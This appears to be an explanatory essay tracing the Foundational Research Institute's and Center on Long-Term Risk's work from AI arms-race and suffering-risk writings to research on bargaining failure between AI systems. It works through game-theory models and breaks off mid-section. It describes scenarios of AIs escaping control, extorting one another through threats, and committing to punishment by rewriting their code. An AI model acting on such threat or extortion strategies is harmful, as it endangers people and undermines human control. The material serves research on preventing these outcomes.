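# From the Foundational Research Institute's writings on conflict to cooperative AI research

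## The institutes, the field and the terms

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that looked for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. From 2013 its members wrote about AI arms races, hostile powers and the worst outcomes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The group became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, and by then its main subject was conflict between advanced AI systems. In December 2020 a separate group of authors gave the name Cooperative AI to a field with a related aim, AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

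### From FRI to CLR

Volunteers set up FRI in July 2013 and spent nothing that year. The group spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Brian Tomasik, one of the founders, had been posting essays on utilitarianism since 2006 and left a job at Microsoft in October 2013 to concentrate on research, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Tomasik writes in an account of his career that he raised all of FRI's 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Jonas Vollmer as another co-founder.

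*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) lists FRI in Berlin as the affiliation of both Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor. Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher at FRI from 2016 to 2018. Tobias Baumann cross-posted *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* from his own website to FRI's blog. It proposes giving an AI agent a harmless extra goal so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent really values. Baumann writes in *About Me* that he also co-founded a different organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering. He now sits on CLR's board.

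FRI was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Berlin charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. EAF's plans for 2018 list FRI as one of three projects, alongside community building in German-speaking countries and fundraising, much of it among professional poker players. FRI was to have the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff and about a third of the budget. It planned to study many topics that year, including population ethics, decision theory, a typology of the worst futures, and how to stop superintelligent AIs from causing suffering when they fight.

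In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation reported that its 2019 research had mostly been about conflicts involving advanced AI. It had also moved from Berlin to London to keep staff and be near other researchers. It had hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics and the main author of its new research agenda.

The new name followed on 6 March 2020. In the announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old brand "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and added that British law protects the word "institute". Staff and friends considered more than 600 names. They put "suffering" in the tagline rather than the name because academics tended to link the word with direct charity and activism. Its absence from the name makes the moral view behind CLR's later papers easier to miss.

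Clifton's agenda slightly predates the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) name on its cover. CLR dates it to January 2020, and the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) first presented it as its own. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. CLR reported in its annual review that Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two lines of work, one on how undesirable "personas" arise in language models and the other on developing safe Pareto improvements. These are ways of changing how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, and they generalise the idea of surrogate goals.

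### Suffering risks

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, so even a small fraction living in misery could together suffer more than everyone in history. An s-risk can therefore come true in a future where most inhabitants live well. Sotala and Gloor use a separate term, "net suffering outcome", for a world in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones.

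FRI's interest in such futures rested on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. Most of these views allow that other things matter too. One thought experiment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) offers a choice between creating a million happy beings on an empty planet and rescuing a thousand miserable beings on another. Many people would choose the rescue, which suggests that they do not weigh new happiness and existing misery on the same scale. Sotala and Gloor argue that people who don't share this intuition still have some reason to want s-risks averted, as long as their ethics counts suffering as bad. A classical utilitarian, however, might accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for a still larger amount of happiness, while a suffering-focused thinker mostly would not.

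### One power or many

A world is unipolar if one actor dominates it and multipolar if several hold comparable power. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) doubts that a unipolar world is necessarily safer from conflict, because scholars of international relations have long disputed which distributions of power are the most peaceful. Clifton grants that it looks safer at first, since a lone ruler has nobody left to fight. Sudden jumps in AI capability would make a unipolar world more likely than gradual progress would.

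Early writing on AI safety mostly dealt with a scenario in which one system becomes far more capable than humanity and pursues a fixed goal as hard as it can. People die as a side effect, or survive in a future shaped by values no human shares. In this scenario, the task is to get that one system's goals right. Clifton associates this focus on unified, agent-like systems with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and FRI shared a version of it. In *Our Mission*, Gloor reasoned that a superintelligence would be so good at preserving its goals that whoever influenced them might shape the next thousands or even millions of years.

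One criticism of this picture is that it drew attention away from what can go wrong among several actors. Clifton makes a mild version of this criticism, saying that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also happen among humans using narrow but powerful AI tools, without any superintelligent agent. The criticism is only partly fair. The agenda cites Bostrom's own 2014 book for the distinction between unipolar and multipolar worlds, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. But that model assumes the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, which gives each team a reason to hurry. What happens if several teams succeed is a different subject, and it got less attention.

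A second distinction concerns how harm comes about. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, while in misuse, someone uses a working system to cause harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and institutions, without one actor's malice or one system's malfunction. Gloor's mission page gives an example from outside AI. He observes that attitudes to animals have improved since the Middle Ages, yet people harm vastly more of them, because better veterinary medicine and nutrition made intensive farming cheap and supply and demand then drove its growth.

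EAF sorted s-risks differently, into those from malevolence, accident and conflict. The categories in the two schemes do not match. A war between two states that both run their AI systems competently may involve no malfunction and no malicious actor, and would then count as structural. A slow transfer of economic power from people to machines may also be structural, but it does not clearly belong under conflict.

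### Three games

Game theorists use social dilemmas to model harm that no player wants. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each player has a reason to defect. Clifton gives three classic cases, each with two players who choose between cooperating and defecting. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T.

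| Game | R | S | T | P | T − R ("greed") | P − S ("fear") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Against a defector, defecting yields −2 and cooperating yields −3. So both defect and get −2, though both would have got −1 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Arms races are the usual example of the dilemma. Both sides would prefer that both disarm, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons.

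In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and defecting means driving straight on. A crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, far worse than the payoff for swerving, so the best reply to a driver who will not swerve is to swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and loses to the other, and a third in which both choose at random. With Clifton's numbers, each driver in the third equilibrium drives straight on one time in ten, because at that rate swerving and driving on both yield −0.1 on average, and the two crash once in a hundred meetings. Committing first also gives a driver an advantage, since visibly throwing away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve, unless the other has just done the same.

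In the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by hunting alone, so greed is no reason to defect. The difficulty is trust, because at these payoffs cooperating is the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

The agenda's formal test for a social dilemma has four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
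- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being the one exploited.
- T − R > 0 or P − S > 0: greed or fear gives some reason to defect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt meet all the conditions. Chicken, with the printed payoffs, narrowly fails the third, because 2R must be greater than T + S and both are 0. Two drivers who took turns swerving would do as well as two who always swerved. Adding any small reward for swerving together would fix this, and the failure doesn't affect Clifton's argument.

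These games leave out much of what real states do, such as hiding their strength, negotiating for months and watching each other in the meantime, so Clifton turns to richer models of bargaining. The agenda's broader term is "cooperation failure", which means a harmful and avoidable outcome of interaction between actors. It covers wars and carried-out threats as well as lasting social dilemmas.

### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

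- July 2013: Volunteers found FRI.
- October 2013: Armstrong and colleagues publish their model of a race to build AI.
- December 2013: Tomasik writes an essay for FRI, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013).
- July 2015: Sotala is among the grantees in the Future of Life Institute's first round of AI safety grants.
- 2016: Oesterheld proposes surrogate goals in unpublished work.
- September 2016: David Althaus and Gloor publish an essay on reducing risks of astronomical suffering.
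- June 2017: Max Daniel presents s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston.
- August 2017: Oesterheld publishes a long paper on cooperation across a multiverse.
- February 2018: FRI's blog carries Baumann's post on surrogate goals.
- Late 2019: EAF moves its headquarters from Berlin to London.
- January 2020: Clifton's conflict agenda appears.
- March 2020: FRI becomes CLR.
- December 2020: A separate group of authors names the field of Cooperative AI.
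- End of 2021: CLR becomes an independent British charity.
- January 2025: Clifton steps down as CLR's executive director.
- 2025: Researchers outside CLR set out the risk of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people.
- April 2026: CLR publishes a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

Four views of what goes wrong when many powerful actors use AI emerged in these years. In FRI's early essays, the danger is arms races and hostile powers. In the conflict agenda, it is that highly capable systems may still fail to bargain their way to a settlement that both would prefer to a fight. The cooperative AI view is that machines lack cooperative skills, which researchers can try to supply. On the structural view, people could lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state without any conflict, even while every system does what its owner asked.

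## The early view: AI races and hostile powers lead to the worst outcomes

Tomasik wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* in December 2013 and revised it until February 2016. He argues that whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, can take over the world, so no state can safely let a hostile one build it first. He names the United States and China as plausible rivals and expects governments to end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with the companies.

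A government could overlook the dangers of such an AI and botch its development, or it could succeed and use the AI for totalitarian ends. Tomasik thinks hostility between states makes both outcomes more likely. A threatened state is more inclined to see AI as a weapon, and a state that fears coming second will skimp on safety to improve its odds.

Hostility also affects whose values the winner's AI serves. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Tomasik doubts that a country in the middle of a cold war would agree to count the enemy's wishes. He concedes that a true extrapolation might correct for this, because more enlightened Americans would also care about the Chinese. But he thinks cruder methods are much more likely, such as an AI that follows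 the ordinary democratic choices of the country that built it, and those might never take the losers' wishes into account.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds that rival teams can't share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik answers that they can't share what they learn about building it either, so secrecy both slows the race and makes it less safe. He couldn't tell which effect was larger.

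Parts of this argument are older than Tomasik's essay. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, described a trade-off between speed and supervision. With more computing power, AIs can think much faster than people or run as many copies, which speeds up progress but leaves humans unable to check the work in detail. Shulman also expected the powers most optimistic or cavalier about the risks to be the most likely to take the lead, in which case it would not be enough for most states to be careful.

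### A model of the race

Tomasik's claim that races reward carelessness comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Armstrong and colleagues. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

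A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams take almost no precautions.

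Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. In equilibrium all teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. So it gains εse/µ. Against that, it loses ε/n, the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

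s = µ / (en)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team sets s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, which is a half chance of winning times a half chance that the AI works. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5. But a team facing a fully careful rival does best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its payoff to 0.54, and the rival then has reason to respond. This is a social dilemma, like the games in the previous section.

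If enmity falls to 0.5, the same formula gives s = 1 and the temptation is gone. If instead three more teams join at full enmity, s drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information changes the result. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and for a given enmity e, its safety s depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. When each of n teams knows only its own capability c, strong teams take more care than weak ones, at s = c/(en − e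 + 1). In both cases, safety is capped at 1.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but with private information it lowers the risk once skill matters enough. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

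Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. They add that rivals in a bitter race might do better to keep their capabilities secret, although secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race, so the percentages illustrate the direction of effects, not actual odds. The model also stops at e = 1, which leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, the hostile powers that an arms-race pessimist should fear most. *IAEA Solution* (2022) criticises such race models for being static, with a finish line that is known in advance. Arms competitions last for an uncertain time that depends partly on what the competitors do, and a static model can't show whether the threat of retaliation would keep them careful. In a LessWrong thread on the paper, *ai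 arms race*, a commenter objected that teams need some safety just to make an AI effective in the real world. That would set a minimum for s, but perhaps a low one, since an AI can be reliable enough to win a race and still be dangerous afterwards.

### Remedies

Tomasik lists a number of things that might prevent or calm a race:

- stronger international institutions, which could punish a state for breaking ranks
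- better treaties against proliferation, and better ways of enforcing them
- verification, because a state that can't check on its rival has to suspect it of arming
- research on what causes arms races and how to avert them
- trade, democracy and other forces that have made war less likely in the past
- moral tolerance and less nationalism
- in the long run, some form of global governance

The point about nationalism corresponds to lowering e in the model. Tomasik remarks that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

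Verification conflicts with the model less than it seems to. In the model, knowing a rival's capability makes things worse, but the equilibrium assumes that the teams have no agreement with each other. Under a treaty, inspectors who confirm that both sides are complying can hold them to a level of safety that neither would choose alone. Inspections might well do harm, though, if they only reveal who is ahead.

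In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) cites a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard, which he found in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. Szilard thought a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the country isn't preparing a surprise attack. Tomasik is also hopeful about trade, and mentions Utah farmers whose alfalfa exports turned China from an enemy into a customer. But he reports the historian Margaret MacMillan's objection that globalisation can feed nativism and that growing interdependence did not prevent the First World War. His personal guess is that any such backlash is short-lived.

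Tomasik was not optimistic about arms control. He cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to make. Greenwood later thought the treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it restricted one use of a known technology and did not halt development. As evidence on the other side, Tomasik points to bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. He suspects that robotic weapons and nanotechnology resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because states can build them in greater secrecy. He writes that the best hope may be a world government with a monopoly on military development, but he warns against relying on one.

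He also did not think that working on these remedies was the best use of money. World peace is an old and popular cause, so he did not expect to find cheap opportunities that everyone else had missed. He suspected that research like that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to give a superintelligence safe goals, had higher expected value. He recommended international cooperation mainly for donors who did not want to fund MIRI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) gives a rough idea of the doubts. It assumes, with deliberate caution, that 50 million people working for 200 years would have a 10% chance of turning a race between nations into a compromise. It then allows a 35% chance that such efforts backfire, for instance by upsetting nuclear deterrence, and this cancels most of the expected benefit.

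Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes the general case for settling instead of fighting. In its example, two movements are racing to build the first AGI. One wants to preserve ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each has an even chance of winning, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so a fight is worth 50 to each. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that the ecologists care about least, and each side values this deal at 60, both do better than by fighting. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement close to their odds of winning. But real opponents are often overconfident or have reason to bluff. Some might even prefer to gamble, such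 as an agent that values resources by the square of their amount, for which an even chance of everything is worth twice as much as a certain half. The worst difficulty is enforcement, because the side that wins an AI race may face no opposition afterwards and so have no need to keep its word. Tomasik called this an urgent subject for research.

### Whether to talk about it

A friend warned Tomasik that writing about AI arms races might help to start one. If governments took the idea seriously, they might start racing earlier, leaving less time for work on safety. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military would try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

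Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about AI races was "not too risky", since the basic idea was already in popular films. Governments can't design verification for a technology they haven't thought about, and if they think about it decades ahead, they are less likely to panic and more likely to negotiate. The prospect of a race is also a better argument for global governance than a general wish for harmony. He still took the worry seriously and mentioned the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any member of a group can act alone, so that the one who most overrates the benefits goes ahead. If talking about AI races did prove seriously dangerous, he suggested, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without mentioning AI.

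When Tomasik posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether he had published an idea while it was still an open question whether it should be published. He replied that he had first consulted people in two private conversations and that the consensus was in favour. Consulting others is a sensible precaution against the unilateralist's curse, though two conversations are a small sample.

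### Objections from 2013

Other readers of the LessWrong post disputed the premise. One pointed out that the first operating system, the first search engine and the first government did not take over the world, and that pioneers usually lose to bigger competitors who come later. Tomasik replied that the first hominid species to reach human-level intelligence did take over. He added that a team with a human-level AI could run it very fast and use it to stay ahead. But he granted that if research stayed public, several teams might remain in close competition even after reaching human-level AI. This is a large concession, because a race loses much of its urgency without one decisive winner, and the problem becomes how several owners of powerful AI get along.

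Commenters criticized verification more sharply. One noted that surveillance would have to catch every attempt by the most powerful governments to secretly develop something that might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. Another quoted fictional scenarios in which an American president rejects mutual monitoring because each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch. Tomasik agreed that checking limits on AI would be much harder than checking nuclear agreements. He mentioned lie detection as a possible answer but wasn't sure that governments would tolerate it.

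Another reader argued that an AI that correctly served only Americans, or only Chinese, would be far better than one that served everybody badly. Tomasik replied that everyone would prefer an AI built around themselves and their friends, and that people include others as a compromise. If the Chinese expect an American AI to ignore them, they have more reason to fear it, and presumably to race. The reader still disagreed, saying that a small secret team doesn't need to compromise with anyone.

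People also disagreed about what sort of game the race is. One commenter considered it a prisoner's dilemma and expected no cooperation. Tomasik pointed out that many such dilemmas repeat, that an international body could pay states to keep to an agreement, and that people's payoffs change as they become more internationalist. Another reader thought the race wasn't a prisoner's dilemma at all, because if an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, it doesn't matter who built it, so every state has reason to join a treaty against building one.

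Katzke and Futerman developed a similar idea at length in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, given these beliefs, a race invites war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the Stag Hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which dilemma teams face depends on their enmity, e. Two teams at e = 1 have a reason to cut corners because they consider a rival's success a disaster, but two teams at e = 0.5 do not. The disagreement is therefore about how bad a foreign victory would be compared with a catastrophe for everyone, which governments may judge differently from researchers.

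### Fail-safe measures

In that model all disasters are equal and score 0. The differences between disasters mattered enormously to FRI, and Gloor (2016) bases a strategy on them in *Suffering-focused AI safety*. Gloor argues that reaching a utopia requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory account of what those values should be, and protect it from failures that are hard to foresee. Ruling out some of the worst futures requires less, so the paper's "fail-safe" approach aims to ensure that if people lose control of an AI, it at least causes less suffering than it otherwise would.

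An AI with no interest in suffering might still cause a great deal of it. To carry out its plans, it may create worker minds, or run detailed simulations of evolution to learn about other civilisations. Evolution has produced many sentient animals, which is weak evidence that the easiest ways to build a mind produce one that can suffer. Unless the AI has some preference against suffering, it would create such minds for even the slightest practical benefit.

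Gloor then asks which uncontrolled AIs would do this most. The standard example of a misaligned AI is a "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It may run few simulations, because they use resources that could go towards paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip could use almost all its resources for defence and research, and Gloor thinks it could create more suffering. The same applies to a system whose only goal is its own reward signal. This would be a reason to do safety work on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The reasoning is ingenious but fragile, as Gloor partly admits in a footnote, because AIs with modest goals may also be easier to bargain with.

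Gloor also warns that a near miss can cause more suffering than total failure. If an AI's makers tried to have it fill the universe with happy people but got the conditions slightly wrong, it might fill the universe with miserable people instead. He wants safety researchers to work first on problems whose solutions would make near misses less likely. He suggests a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. For early experiments, he suggests dummy goals that are easy to program and would do little harm if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful.

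Gloor acknowledges that such measures are easiest to introduce where researchers already worry about safety. But if Tomasik's argument about races is right, the teams most likely to lose control are those that skimp on precautions to win. These teams have little reason to spend effort on a backup.

The paper credits Tomasik with its central idea. The subtitle of the version Gloor published under FRI's name suggested that fail-safe measures might be the group's "top intervention". Gloor explains that FRI had neglected these measures because it was too absorbed in the question of whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering.

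### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor reuse much of this material in their 2017 paper and argue that superintelligence could be a remedy. A superintelligence that became the single highest authority in the world could prevent almost any outcome that conflicted with its goals. Without one, people could use advanced technology for cruelty, such as keeping prisoners alive to punish them indefinitely or filling games with sentient characters who exist to be hurt. Competition could also drive civilisation towards misery that nobody wanted. An aligned superintelligence could stop all of this, so Sotala and Gloor recommend ordinary alignment research to people worried about s-risks.

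A badly designed AI could produce an s-risk. It might build workers that suffer, or create and mistreat simulated minds, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". It might also realise human values in a flawed form, for example by giving too much weight to old values that excused suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams.

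Sotala and Gloor report two arguments that astronomical suffering is unlikely. Ben West argues that people are mostly lazy and not evil. They farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. But he grants that the desire for efficiency could still lead to massive suffering. Shulman argues that if future civilisations make any minds purely for pleasure or purely for pain, even a slight bias towards kindness would tip the total towards happiness. His argument concerns the overall balance, and Sotala and Gloor reply that if minds can be made purely for pain, astronomical suffering also becomes more likely, since someone might create them for extortion. These arguments do little to establish how probable such suffering is.

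The texts differ in how much they blame on conflict:

| Text | Conflict between actors | One badly designed system | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2013 | Haste, AI as a weapon, a winner who ignores the losers' values | A government botches its AI, more probably under threat | Totalitarian use |
| Gloor, 2016 | War between AIs that meet in space, an AI built to punish a hated group | Suffering workers and simulations, near misses | Owners who enjoy cruelty |
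| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Extortion, arms races that make alignment harder | Suffering workers, mind crime, flawed values | Competitive pressure, technologies for cruelty |

Only Tomasik's essay focuses on rivalry, and it covers suffering only briefly. The two later papers discuss suffering at length and attribute most of it to a single system with the wrong goals. The argument that a race leads to the worst outcomes requires combining all three texts. Rivalry makes people careless, carelessness produces an AI that nobody controls, and some uncontrolled AIs create suffering on a vast scale. Each step is plausible, but the last depends on unsettled questions about which machines can suffer.

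Extortion can cause suffering without any such accident. If one AI aims to prevent suffering, an opponent can create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to get its way. Sotala and Gloor notice that this undermines one of their own proposals, which is to give an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering. That looks safe in a world with a single superintelligence, but if there are several, the others gain a reason to produce suffering as a means of coercion. Sotala and Gloor mention that it might help never to give an AI a full description of human values, as Yudkowsky suggested. An AI without one could not work out what people would find worse than death, so a small error could not make it bring that about, and it would be harder to extort. For extortion in particular, they recommend targeted research in economics, game theory and decision theory.

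## The conflict agenda's view: capable AI systems may fail to bargain

Clifton set out a programme of such research. It concerns how two AI systems could end up fighting even if neither is badly designed, each does what its owners intended, and both know that a fight would be wasteful.

Clifton expects AI to change bargaining in three ways. AI systems may be able to bind themselves to a course of action more firmly than people can. They may rewrite their own goals or build successors with different ones. They may also model each other closely, perhaps by reading each other's code. These changes could make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but also make threats easier to issue and harder to withdraw. Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may increase massively with the capabilities of those involved. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make these failures less likely.

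### Why rational opponents fight

War is a puzzle for game theorists because it destroys things that the two sides could have shared. James Fearon, whose argument Tomasik had already used, gave three reasons why rational states might fight all the same:

- They can't trust each other to keep to a settlement.
- Each has private information about its chances of winning, and a motive to misrepresent it.
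- They want something that they can't divide, and neither can compensate the other for giving it up.

Clifton sets the last reason aside with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses of 15 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to the second. If both trust a computer simulation in which the first country wins 60% of the time, they can instead run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. This is worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second, so each avoids the losses of war without having to divide the territory.

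The lottery only works if the loser hands over the territory and the countries agree on the odds. These conditions can fail because of Fearon's other two problems, which Clifton considers the most plausible causes of war between rational agents.

Trust can fail even when both sides know everything. Suppose the first country is in decline, and in ten years its chance of winning will be only 0.2. The second country could offer it half the territory permanently, and today both would prefer that to war. But in ten years the second country could expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from a war, so it would concede at most 35 and would have a reason to break its promise. The first country can get 45 by fighting now, so it attacks unless the second country can commit to keeping its promise.

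Private information can also prevent a deal. If the first country believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it expects 65 from a war. If the second believes its own chance is 0.6, it expects 45. Together they want 110 from a territory worth 100, so no split will satisfy both. With total war costs of 30, they can find a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.3. Clifton reports a more general result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. In their model, either side can reject a settlement and go to war, and a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. The settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side turns out to be as strong as it could be.

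AI could help with both problems, for example if machines could prove facts about their strength or lock themselves into a treaty. Clifton cautions that two parties who disagree about the odds may also disagree about which simulation to trust, and would then have to bargain over that. They could ask a neutral party to estimate the odds, but they would first have to agree on which one.

Some evidence from people suggests that enforcement matters. Clifton cites an experiment by Kai Quek in which players in a war game went to war much more often when nothing enforced their commitments. This fits Fearon's account, though it can't show how machines would behave.

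### Threats and commitment races

A threat works only if its target believes it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy something and the target refuses to pay. Destroying it would take effort and couldn't undo the refusal, so a rational blackmailer wouldn't do it. A rational target foresees this and refuses. Game theorists formalize this reasoning as "subgame perfect equilibrium", a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan remains rational at every later stage of the game. When two such players meet only once, neither ever carries out a threat.

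Clifton doubts that this result protects anyone in practice. A blackmailer who expects to meet many targets can build a reputation by carrying out some threats. A blackmailer can also make a threat credible by giving up the option of backing down. People also punish others at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can either accept or leave both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair offers. AI systems that imitate people, or that learn by playing against other agents, may acquire the same habit of punishing others at their own expense.

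That last step may be easy for machines, since a programmer can write a punishment into an AI's code and the AI need not hesitate to carry it out. But Clifton also sees a difficulty for AIs, which did not evolve signals like the visible anger that helps people show they mean what they say.

If a commitment gives an advantage, each side has a reason to make it first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this to agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to commit early, while it still knows little about the others and hasn't thought the matter through. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but their rules for what counts as a reasonable demand differ slightly. When they meet years later, each takes the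 other for a bully, and neither can back down.

Kokotajlo described his own claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though in September 2020 he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important to think about. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that this may not hold for AIs, because an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code and concern for reputation may restrain it less.

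Some decision theorists doubt that sensible agents would end up in such a race. Suppose two players have to split $10, and one commits to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. The other considers $5 fair and accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the first player would have done better to propose an even split. This policy deters an opponent who works it out before making a demand. But an opponent who guessed the policy wrong may already have committed to the $6 demand, and then both players get nothing slightly more than one time in six.

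Openness could prevent some dangerous commitments and encourage others, so it isn't clear whether it makes these races better or worse. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is ready. But a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

One remedy is for an agent to commit to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split, instead of threatening to fight unless it gets everything. In the Chicken game described earlier, drivers who choose at random get −0.1 each on average, so both would do better with an arrangement that gave them 0. Clifton admits that a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal fails if the two sides calculate the split differently. Committing to a bargaining procedure, with offers and counter-offers, might be more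 reliable.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a simple model of conditional commitment in 2004. Each player in a game submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

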